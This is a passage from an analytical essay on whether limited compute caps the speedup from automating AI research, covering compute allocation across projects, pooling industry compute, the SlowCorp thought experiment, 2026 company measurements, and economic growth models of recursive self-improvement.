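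Researchers also can't all move to the chosen project. Someone who has spent years on video models would need time to become useful on a different problem, and the Sora researchers stayed fairly close to their old subject when OpenAI closed the app. The code red transfers show that some people can move at short notice. Still, the difficulty of moving people explains separate teams better than it explains divided compute, because in principle the other teams could write code and read old results while one project had all the compute.

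Researchers might not stay long if they had to wait for chips, because they want to run experiments and competitors would give them the chips to do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers often leave universities, which have little compute, for companies with more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, so both replacing them and paying them to wait are expensive. Epoch AI reports that staff costs at MiniMax were about a third of its spending on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, and at Z.ai about 40% in the first half of that year. These figures include staff who do no research, so they somewhat overstate the cost of leaving researchers without chips.

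Internal politics also plays a part, since managers who have to keep many teams happy will tend to give each of them some compute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is one side of a dispute, but it suggests that even a public promise from the top of a company doesn't settle who gets the compute.

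Separate deadlines seem to me the best supported of these explanations, because MiniMax's spending follows its revenue fairly closely. The evidence on staff and politics is mostly anecdotal. But any one of these factors could keep a company from concentrating its compute even if the exponent is high, so the spread of compute across projects is only weak evidence that the exponent is low.

### Small changes and large ones

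A well-run company might seem to provide better evidence, because its managers would already have moved any chips that would be more useful in another project. The last chip should therefore be about equally useful in every project, which economists call equal *marginal returns*. That might suggest there is little to gain from moving compute around.

The division means that a company has little to gain from moving a small amount of compute between projects. Suppose it runs 20 identical projects, each with a twentieth of the compute, and a project's speed is proportional to its compute raised to some exponent. Moving 1% of one project's chips to another would slow the first by about as much as it sped up the second, whatever the exponent, so managers considering the move would see almost no net gain. But a project that received all the chips would go 2.1 times as fast if the exponent were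 0.25 and 9.5 times as fast if it were 0.75.

The exponent can also fall as a project gets more chips, so managers who know from experience what 10% more chips would do may have no idea what 20 times as many would do.

When marginal returns are equal across projects, the company can't increase its total progress by moving a small amount of compute from one project to another. If returns also diminish smoothly in every project, moving a large amount won't increase the total either. But equal marginal returns don't limit how much faster one project could go if the company let the others stop.

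Companies' choices are slightly easier to see when their compute grows, because they have more room to choose. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Epoch AI notes that a company with a million could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the one before. For GPT-5 at least, OpenAI did not put its new chips into one ever-larger training run. It had other uses for them, including serving many more customers, so we again learn little about how fast such a run would have gone.

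### Pooling several companies' compute

Governments could also ask whether a whole industry would go faster if it concentrated its efforts on one project. Several US companies are working on similar models, and some people have proposed merging their efforts into one national project.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. A national project that pooled their compute could also stop serving customers and use everything for research. Assuming all five split their compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did, the project would have seven times OpenAI's research compute.

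| National project | Research compute, compared with OpenAI's | Speedup at *a* = 0.25 | Speedup at *a* = 0.5 | Speedup at *a* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still serves customers | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Does only research | 7 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

The higher exponents are more plausible for a national programme than for a single research project, because a national programme could use the extra chips to run more projects at once, as Douglas guesses Gemini could. Giving up customers would also mean losing their revenue. Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and without such income somebody else would have to pay for the next generation of chips.

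The best argument for pooling compute is that companies probably repeat a lot of each other's work. They use most of their research compute to find out what works, and they keep many of the answers secret. If all five companies were running the same experiments, a merged project could run up to 3.5 times as many different experiments as OpenAI does now. If their experiments didn't overlap at all, merging would add no new ones, but everyone would see all the results.

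Nobody outside the companies knows how much of each other's work they duplicate. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on things other than final runs, even though both are behind the frontier and could in theory copy what others have learned. This suggests that companies repeat a good deal of each other's work. But ideas already travel between companies through publications, gossip and people changing jobs. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute. A merger would add less if ideas already spread quickly.

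Pooling existing chips would also be faster than building a very large data centre, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to three years. A government could in principle reassign chips much sooner. But the advantage would not last, because companies' compute is growing so fast. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, and at that rate a company's compute grows 3.5-fold in about ten months. A merger that took ten months to organise would therefore lose most of its advantage.

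It might well take that long, because the chips aren't interchangeable. Anthropic alone uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD. Many separate experiments could run on such a mixture, but spreading a single training run across all of it would be very difficult. The merged project would gain more in throughput than in the speed of its largest run.

A national project could also lose the variety that comes from having several companies. Epoch AI argues that developers with little compute have a stronger reason to try risky ideas for saving compute, and gives DeepSeek's more efficient methods as an example. Companies that can afford very large runs may prefer proven methods, because a failure costs them more. A national project would have the largest runs. It could set aside compute for unusual ideas, but one group of managers would decide which ideas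 received it.

Research speed also depends on management, through thousands of decisions about hiring, code, data and which experiments to drop. With five companies, the best-run one can make faster progress than the rest. If differences in management make research speeds vary between companies with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the best of five would be about 35% faster than average. If a national project were only averagely well run, a speedup of 1.9 from extra compute would shrink to 1.4 over the best company, and extra bureaucracy could remove the rest. On balance, I would expect a modest gain after a slow start, but a badly run merger could easily leave progress slower than before.

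Companies can also get some of the benefit of a merger without merging. Anthropic pays SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for its capacity once delivery is complete, and the two companies keep their own research plans. Dean forecast that the largest two or three developers would each use 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. If he is right, even a project with every AI chip in the world would have only five to seven times as much compute as one of those developers.

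## What happens inside a company when AI does the research work?

AI systems that plan tests, write code and read results would speed up the parts of a project that extra chips can't, but they would not shorten a training run on the same chips. How much a company gains therefore depends on how its experiments change.

Suppose a company has 20 projects under way. Each needs three months of human work and three months of experiments. At any time half of the projects are in the experiment phase, and each of those ten uses 10% of the research compute, so the chips are always busy. A project's latency is six months, and the company's throughput is 20/6, or about 3.3 projects a month.

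Now AI takes over the human part and does it 30 times as fast, in about three days. If ten projects still run experiments at once, each project takes 3.1 months, which is 1.9 times as fast as before. Throughput stays at 3.3 projects a month, because the chips have room for ten projects' experiments and each project still occupies its share for three months.

Even the shorter latency depends on the company having fewer projects under way. Little's law, a rule that holds for any steady queue, is

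latency = projects under way / throughput

Ten projects are running experiments and hardly any are in the three-day stage before that, so the company has only 10.3 projects under way. If its managers kept 20 going, perhaps because AI researchers produce proposals so easily, almost half would be waiting for chips at any moment. The average project would again take six months, and the company would have gained nothing from its automated researchers.

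Faster AI wouldn't help much either. If the thinking and coding took no time, a project would take three months instead of 3.1.

The company could also give all its chips to one project at a time. If the experiments have a compute exponent of 0.3, ten times the chips makes them twice as fast, so they take 1.5 months. The whole project takes 1.6 months, which is 3.7 times as fast as before automation. But the company finishes only 0.6 projects a month, about a fifth as many as when it splits the chips among ten projects.

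An exponent of 0.3 is near the bottom of the range for large training runs. If the experiments were small tests with an exponent of 0.9, the project would take about two weeks and throughput would fall only to 2.1 projects a month.

Automation makes concentrating compute more useful to a company in a hurry. When people did the work, putting all the chips on one project would have cut its latency only from 6 months to 4.5, and the chips would have sat idle for two-thirds of that time unless another project used them. With AI doing the work, concentration cuts latency from 3.1 months to 1.6, and the chips are idle only 6% of the time.

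### If AI needs fewer experiments

So far we have assumed that AI researchers work faster than people but need just as many experiments. They might also choose experiments better, set them up with fewer mistakes, or learn more from each result. Suppose they need half as many experiments per result, so that each project uses its tenth of the chips for a month and a half.

| Situation | Latency (months) | Speedup of one project | Throughput (projects a month) |
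|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| AI does the human part 30 times as fast | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| The same, with all chips on one project | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| AI also needs half as many experiments, chips shared | 1.6 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| AI also needs half as many experiments, all chips on one project | 0.9 | 7.0 | 1.2 |

Halving the number of experiments a project needs shortens it as much as concentrating all the company's chips on it. It also doubles the number of projects the company finishes in a given time, while concentrating the chips cuts that number to a fifth. For a company whose chips are always busy, reducing the number of experiments is worth far more than reducing thinking time.

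The effect on latency depends on which experiments the AI drops. The table assumes the dropped experiments would have run one after another. If they would have run side by side instead, each project's experiments would still take three months but use only 5% of the chips, so 20 projects could run experiments at once. Latency would stay at 3.1 months, and throughput would still double.

### What five researchers expected

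It is hard to say how many experiments AI researchers would save. In 2024, Forethought interviewed five people about a version of this question. In their scenario, a company would have 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, and enough extra chips to run the copies. This would give the company 900 times as much thinking.

Each interviewee picked a real project that had taken at least a month and guessed how long it would have taken in this scenario. They then guessed how long the company would need to make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The table converts their answers into speedups.

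| Researcher | One project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for 3 years' worth, 2 to 2.5 for 10 years' worth, 3 for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, or possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 years' worth |

Forethought summarises the answers about overall progress as 2 to 20 times faster, though Researcher 1 answered only 1.5 times for the first three years' worth of progress.

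Researcher 3 thought an eight-month project could take only two to seven days, which is 35 to 120 times as fast. Each copy thinks just 30 times as fast as a person, so a 120-fold speedup would require the copies to divide the work and skip most of the waiting for experiments.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or shrink with time. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a bigger speedup over longer stretches of progress, while Researcher 4 expected it to fall from a factor of 10 to about 3. One good reason to expect a fall is that a company that makes ten years of progress in three gets only three years' growth in its stock of chips. For the speedup to grow, the AI researchers would have to find methods that need less compute, or a new approach to AI altogether, which one interviewee thought likely within three to ten years.

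They disagreed most about better prioritisation, meaning a better division of chips and staff among teams. Researcher 5 thought it would speed up a project by 5%, and Researcher 1 thought 20%. Researcher 2 estimated a speedup of roughly 1.5 to 2 times, while Researcher 4 said prioritisation didn't matter very much. Researcher 3 guessed 10 to 100 times, with a very wide range of possibilities.

If the gain came from skipping experiments that weren't worth running, a 5% gain would let the company with 20 projects finish 3.5 projects a month instead of 3.3, and a hundredfold gain would let it finish more than 300.

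The interviewees gave reasons for both views. One said that companies already work hard to use their chips well, particularly for large experiments. Another said that human companies waste a lot because some teams do work of doubtful value and executives can't take in all the information they need. Copies of one AI model might coordinate much better. But the second interviewee also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies run anyway.

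If a few experiments produce most of the value, choosing experiments better could matter a great deal. One interviewee thought AI systems doing research might pick more of the valuable ones. Another thought that good human researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

The individual answers don't fit together well. Forethought asked about four sources of gain: avoiding bugs, designing experiments better, running them at smaller scale and setting better priorities. Multiplying Researcher 5's four figures gives at most a factor of 1.5, well below their estimate of 3 to 10 for overall progress. Multiplying Researcher 3's gives at least 400, far above their overall estimate of 20. Multiplying isn't strictly valid, because some of the gains overlap and some apply only to the experimental part of a project. Still, gaps this large suggest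 that people find it very hard to turn a view about the details of research into an estimate for the whole company.

Some interviewees thought copies of the AI could get around the chip shortage instead of using the existing chips more efficiently. The copies could write high-quality text to train the next model, or earn money in other businesses to buy more chips. The company's output would then rise even if each experiment still needed as much compute as before.

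### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Another way to estimate the gain from much faster researchers is to imagine having much slower ones. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* does this with a company called SlowCorp. It also imagines AutomatedCorp, a company where AI does all the research.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
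| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they would experience one calendar year as the 50 years shown in the table. The company's 10 million chips would also seem 50 times slower to them, so the chips are listed in the table as 200,000.

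Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. If so, NormalCorp gets at least ten times as much done with the same total compute. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so it should also bring at least a roughly tenfold gain, and his best guess is twentyfold.

The similarity is partly by design. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, which has five times as many as SlowCorp. Greenblatt chose these numbers to allow for the parallelisation penalty, the loss of output per researcher when more of them work at once. If output grows with the number of researchers to the power 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, each increase in staff roughly triples output.

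The argument is a way to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone can reasonably expect little from AutomatedCorp if they also think SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp. But if they think SlowCorp would be crippled and AutomatedCorp would barely be faster than NormalCorp, they have to explain why today's researchers happen to be just fast enough that extra speed would add little.

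The company with 20 projects illustrates one possible explanation. If its staff became 30 times slower, the human part of each project would take 90 months, and throughput would fall to a fifteenth of its old level. Making the same staff 30 times faster wouldn't raise throughput at all, because the company already had exactly enough people to keep its chips busy.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider a similar objection, that AI research may be like a farm, which would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of the water but not much more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research works this way. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet set off the current boom, and extra compute kept being useful throughout. They argue that this could not have happened if labour and compute had to stay in a narrow ratio.

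That answer also exposes a weakness in the 20-project example, which assumes that every result takes three months of experiments, however fast the researchers are. A company with slow staff and idle chips would run large automatic searches to save its people's time, while one with very fast AI researchers would have them think harder about each experiment to save chip time. Formal models of AI progress depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace chips in this way.

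Greenblatt also asks us to imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly. Hiring researchers who think at human speed would dramatically improve their progress, yet they could make the same argument we do for why faster researchers wouldn't help. He says we should expect similar gains from going beyond human speed, unless we have a particular reason to think the returns to faster thinking run out there. He accepts that experiments that vary the amount of labour could provide such a reason.

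### Objections to the comparison

Several people who replied to *Slow corporations* thought the two steps differ in important ways. The commenter who expected SlowCorp to do much better if AI development had always worked under its limits added that AutomatedCorp would also inherit methods developed for a very different ratio of people to chips. The fair comparison would then be with a SlowCorp that had already adapted to its limits, and the commenter couldn't guess how well it would do.

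This is a good objection to the guess of ten for SlowCorp, because much of that factor may come from how sudden the change is. The growth in compute since AlexNet is only a partial rebuttal, because researchers had more than a decade to adapt. But AutomatedCorp would adapt much faster than a human company, because its researchers think 50 times as fast. They could do about a year's worth of rethinking in a week, although they would still have to wait for experiments to check the results.

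Another commenter thought the scarce resource might be experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than compute in general. The largest runs grew along with total compute, so a company still couldn't run many experiments near that size. On this view, the history since AlexNet doesn't show what happens when labour grows and the number of large experiments stays fixed. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2.

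Greenblatt replied that this would be true only if small experiments were very poor guides to larger ones. The extreme version would also mean that past discoveries are useless for future models, yet developers still use Transformers and mixture-of-experts designs that began at much smaller scales. A third participant took a middle position in which old discoveries keep their value but new ones need ever larger experiments. That seems the most plausible of the three, and it would mean that AutomatedCorp's gains would be large at first, then shrink as it ran out of discoveries that need only small experiments.

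The limits on how fast a training run can go raised a different problem. To avoid the difficulty of spreading SlowCorp's work over so many chips, Greenblatt suggests imagining that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that each run 50 times faster than an H100, and that AutomatedCorp has 10 million that each run 50 times slower. The commenter who had pointed to slow data movement found this hard to imagine.

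Setting the problem aside is reasonable in an argument about how much a company gets done in a year, but it means we can infer very little about latency from the factor of 20. A three-month training run would feel like 12.5 years to AutomatedCorp's researchers. They could work on other projects in the meantime, so the company's output might still be high, but any project that needed several such runs in a row would take most of a year.

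AutomatedCorp may also get less from its 200,000 researchers than their number suggests. A commenter warned that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that combining their work would get harder as the number of groups grew. The commenter thought a tenfold gain more likely than a twentyfold one. One of Forethought's interviewees similarly worried that the copies would create work for one another because they would have to review each other's code.

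Greenblatt answered that most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from its researchers' speed. Even with a harsh parallelisation penalty, the extra workers would add something to the 50-fold increase in speed. Duplicated work therefore better supports lowering the estimate somewhat than rejecting it.

How much researchers gain from thinking for longer could matter more. One commenter described automation as having more people who can think for longer between experiments, and suspected that the extra thinking would quickly become less useful. Researchers learn which ideas are promising mostly by running experiments. If AI researchers have to learn the same way, thinking 50 times as fast won't make their judgement 50 times as good, and the shortage of experiments will slow their learning as well as their projects.

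To raise its throughput 20-fold on the same chips, the company with 20 projects would need to get each result with a twentieth of the experiments. It might also need chips to run the AI researchers, which Greenblatt assumes would take a fifth of AutomatedCorp's compute. If the company with 20 projects also gave up a fifth of its chips, its throughput would fall from 3.3 to 2.7 projects a month, and to reach 20 times the original rate it would need to get each result with a twenty-fifth of the experiments. A smaller saving could be enough if the AI researchers produced more valuable results, since the comparison is about total progress and not the number of finished projects.

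### What companies measured in 2026

No company has automated its research nearly this far, but in 2026 several companies published figures on how much of the work AI does. Most are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, says evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

Anthropic has created an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, based on internal records such as Slack messages. The index scores work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and fully automated none of it. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now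 leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

The index measures who does the work, so it is weak evidence of how fast the work goes. If 26% of the human part of each project took no time, the company with 20 projects would cut its latency from 6 months to 5.2. Claude also helps people with most of the remaining work, so the real saving could be larger, but the index doesn't measure it.

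The best estimate of Anthropic's overall speed comes from staff of METR, an outside group, who worked at the company from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

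The result depends heavily on the method. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmarks also cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement.

Anthropic's published estimates were lower and fell short of a sustained doubling. Infobae reports that the technical document for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, excluding the newest unreleased models. Zvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems) says the document for Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5. It also says that Greenblatt, who guesses 20 for AutomatedCorp, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

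METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the example with 20 projects, faster human work by itself leaves throughput unchanged. Anthropic's progress may have sped up anyway because AI put chips to work that had sat idle while people wrote code, helped researchers get more from each experiment, or sped up work that needs little compute. These explanations imply very different effects from further automation, because a company can put its idle chips to work only once.

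Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the lead author of the 2018 batch-size paper, defended the removal, arguing that revealing the causes could help others speed up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

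In informal polls, staff at Anthropic gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence and had already warned, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that people find such surveys hard to answer accurately. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company's overall progress could speed up much less. In the example, doing the human part 12 times as fast would make a project only 1.8 times as fast and would not raise throughput.

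People also slow down the AI agents. At Anthropic, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. One person can run several sessions at once, so a waiting agent doesn't necessarily delay a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code has become a bottleneck, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The assumption that AI does the human part 30 times as fast therefore requires both that the model is fast and that people stop checking most of its work.

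OpenAI reports a similar mix of heavy use and human supervision. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This could be because agents helped them set up experiments faster, but the company's compute also grew a lot over the same period, which would allow more experiments per person even if the agents had contributed nothing.

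A security restriction in August provided rare evidence on whether chips or people were limiting the work. On 7 August, OpenAI limited where researchers could run Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number used for reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

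Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, as we would expect if a shortage of chips limited the company's throughput. Some of the replacement experiments may have been much less valuable than the ones they displaced, and OpenAI didn't report their results. But if researchers found work for most of the freed chips within a week, faster AI researchers would probably have lengthened the queue more than they increased the number of experiments running.

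## How do models of AI acceleration account for this limit?

In the company with 20 projects, every result took the same amount of chip time, however fast or clever the researchers were, so automating the human work did not increase throughput. Forecasters mostly use less rigid models, in which extra thinking can replace some of the chips. They often express their results as an *acceleration multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI progresses when AI does the research than when it doesn't. These models can produce a multiplier of about two or progress that accelerates without limit, depending on a few poorly measured numbers.

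### Many researchers working at once

Most of the models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capabilities, and let *R* be the amount of research going on at one time. Then

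improvement in *A* per year = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

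Suppose AI does all the research, and a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips whenever *A* doubles. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the annual percentage growth of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 7%, so progress keeps accelerating. If β is 0.6 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so the acceleration doesn't last.

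Progress therefore accelerates by itself if λ/β, the *return to research*, is more than 1. Economists can estimate this ratio without knowing λ or β separately, because when growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses such evidence to argue that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

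The equation makes the strong assumption that the penalty for parallel work is the same at every scale. Going from 4 million researchers to 8 million therefore speeds up progress by the same percentage as going from 4,000 to 8,000. The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

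### When labour grows and compute doesn't

So far *R* has been a single quantity. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, modellers usually split it into research compute, *K*, and research labour, *L*, and combine them with a constant-elasticity function:

*R* = [*w* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *K* and *L* both start at 1, and *w* is the weight on compute. ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with *K* held at 1, *R* approaches an upper limit of *w*^(1/ρ).

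With equal weights, the ceiling is 5.7 if ρ is −0.4 and 32 if ρ is −0.2. The table shows how quickly research approaches each ceiling.

| Labour multiplied by | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The value −0.4 comes from economists' estimates that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI used the −0.4 value to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration driven by software alone. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, thinks the ceiling for AI research is higher and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

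Some of Davidson's reasons concern the manufacturing estimates, which come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Automated research might change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Most of the estimates also measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ come out closer to zero. Reorganising a factory might take decades, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

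The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers but not of improving them. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median guess was six times. He adds that there are several possible routes to better AI, some of which need few large experiments, and a company could choose the one least limited by a shortage of chips.

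A limit below 10 also seems implausible to him, given how much an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could do to design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. This is his weakest argument because it relies on a guess about the quantity in dispute, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit. The point about better workers is more convincing, since the function doesn't account for researchers who learn more from the same experiment.

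The table already shows a threefold gap between the results for −0.2 and 0 when labour has grown a thousandfold, which is large for anyone forecasting a few years of progress. Davidson, however, says the difference between the two values matters little until labour has grown by several powers of ten.

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute, which Davidson treats as less important and sets at one half. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 20 if compute has a weight of 0.3 and only 2.4 if it has a weight of 0.7. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains how to estimate such weights. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the amount of research it does, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. MiniMax spends about a third as much on staff as on research compute, which suggests a weight of about 0.75 for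 compute. The ceiling would then be 2.1 with ρ at −0.4 and 4.2 with ρ at −0.2.

That is a rough calculation from one company behind the frontier, and companies may buy chips partly for future needs. Still, anyone quoting a ceiling of 32 should explain why they weight labour and compute equally.

### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies directly. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Their method relies on the fact that a company will buy more of an input when it becomes relatively cheap. How much more it buys shows how well that input replaces the other:

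ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. An estimate above 1 means that labour and compute are substitutes, so a fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on research. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58.

They then tried a version in which researchers need *near-frontier experiments*, which are close in size to the largest training runs. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest runs, multiplied by a constant that allows for learning from smaller tests. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments. Adding twice the larger of the two reported standard errors gives only about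 0.7, close to the figure for manufacturing.

Both results can come from the same history. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 380 times as much research compute per employee. Since 380 is about 10^2.58, the elasticity seems to be 2.58. Now suppose the company's largest training run also grew 380-fold. A near-frontier experiment then costs 38 times as much relative to wages, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. It apparently found nothing to replace them with, so the elasticity seems to be zero.

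The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The result would hardly change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. They warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Denain and Wu later concluded that much of what OpenAI called training compute probably also went to experiments.

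A statistical reason to prefer the near-frontier version is that accounting for the size of the largest runs completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if compute alone were the right input. But the data are too limited to put much weight on, because there are only 27 observations from four fast-growing companies, and several of the wages are estimated from job advertisements and salary websites.

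### Do experiments have to be near the frontier?

Whitfill and Wu originally concluded that if labour and compute are complements, software alone could cause runaway progress only if ideas became easier to find over time, which they thought fairly implausible. This leaves out the possibility that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. If the number of AI researchers doubles as well, both inputs to research double, and so does *R*, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Growth is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), as in Jones's equation.

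Whitfill accepted this argument in a forum discussion, and added that whether the inputs are complements matters only if returns are high enough for runaway growth in one kind of efficiency but not the other. The ceiling of 5.7 or 32 therefore applies to a company that can't reduce the compute its experiments need. Whether a company can do so depends on whether small experiments remain informative as the best models improve. If researchers need experiments near the frontier, efficiency gains don't let the company run more of them, because the gains make the largest run and the experiments more capable by the same amount.

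Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of a company's compute. He also notes that the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous ten years, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If these were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Greenblatt took a similar view in the discussion of SlowCorp.

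The historical argument is good evidence against the extreme version, in which only near-frontier experiments count. It is less convincing as a guide to what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because training compute was growing throughout those ten years. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may have needed that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula:

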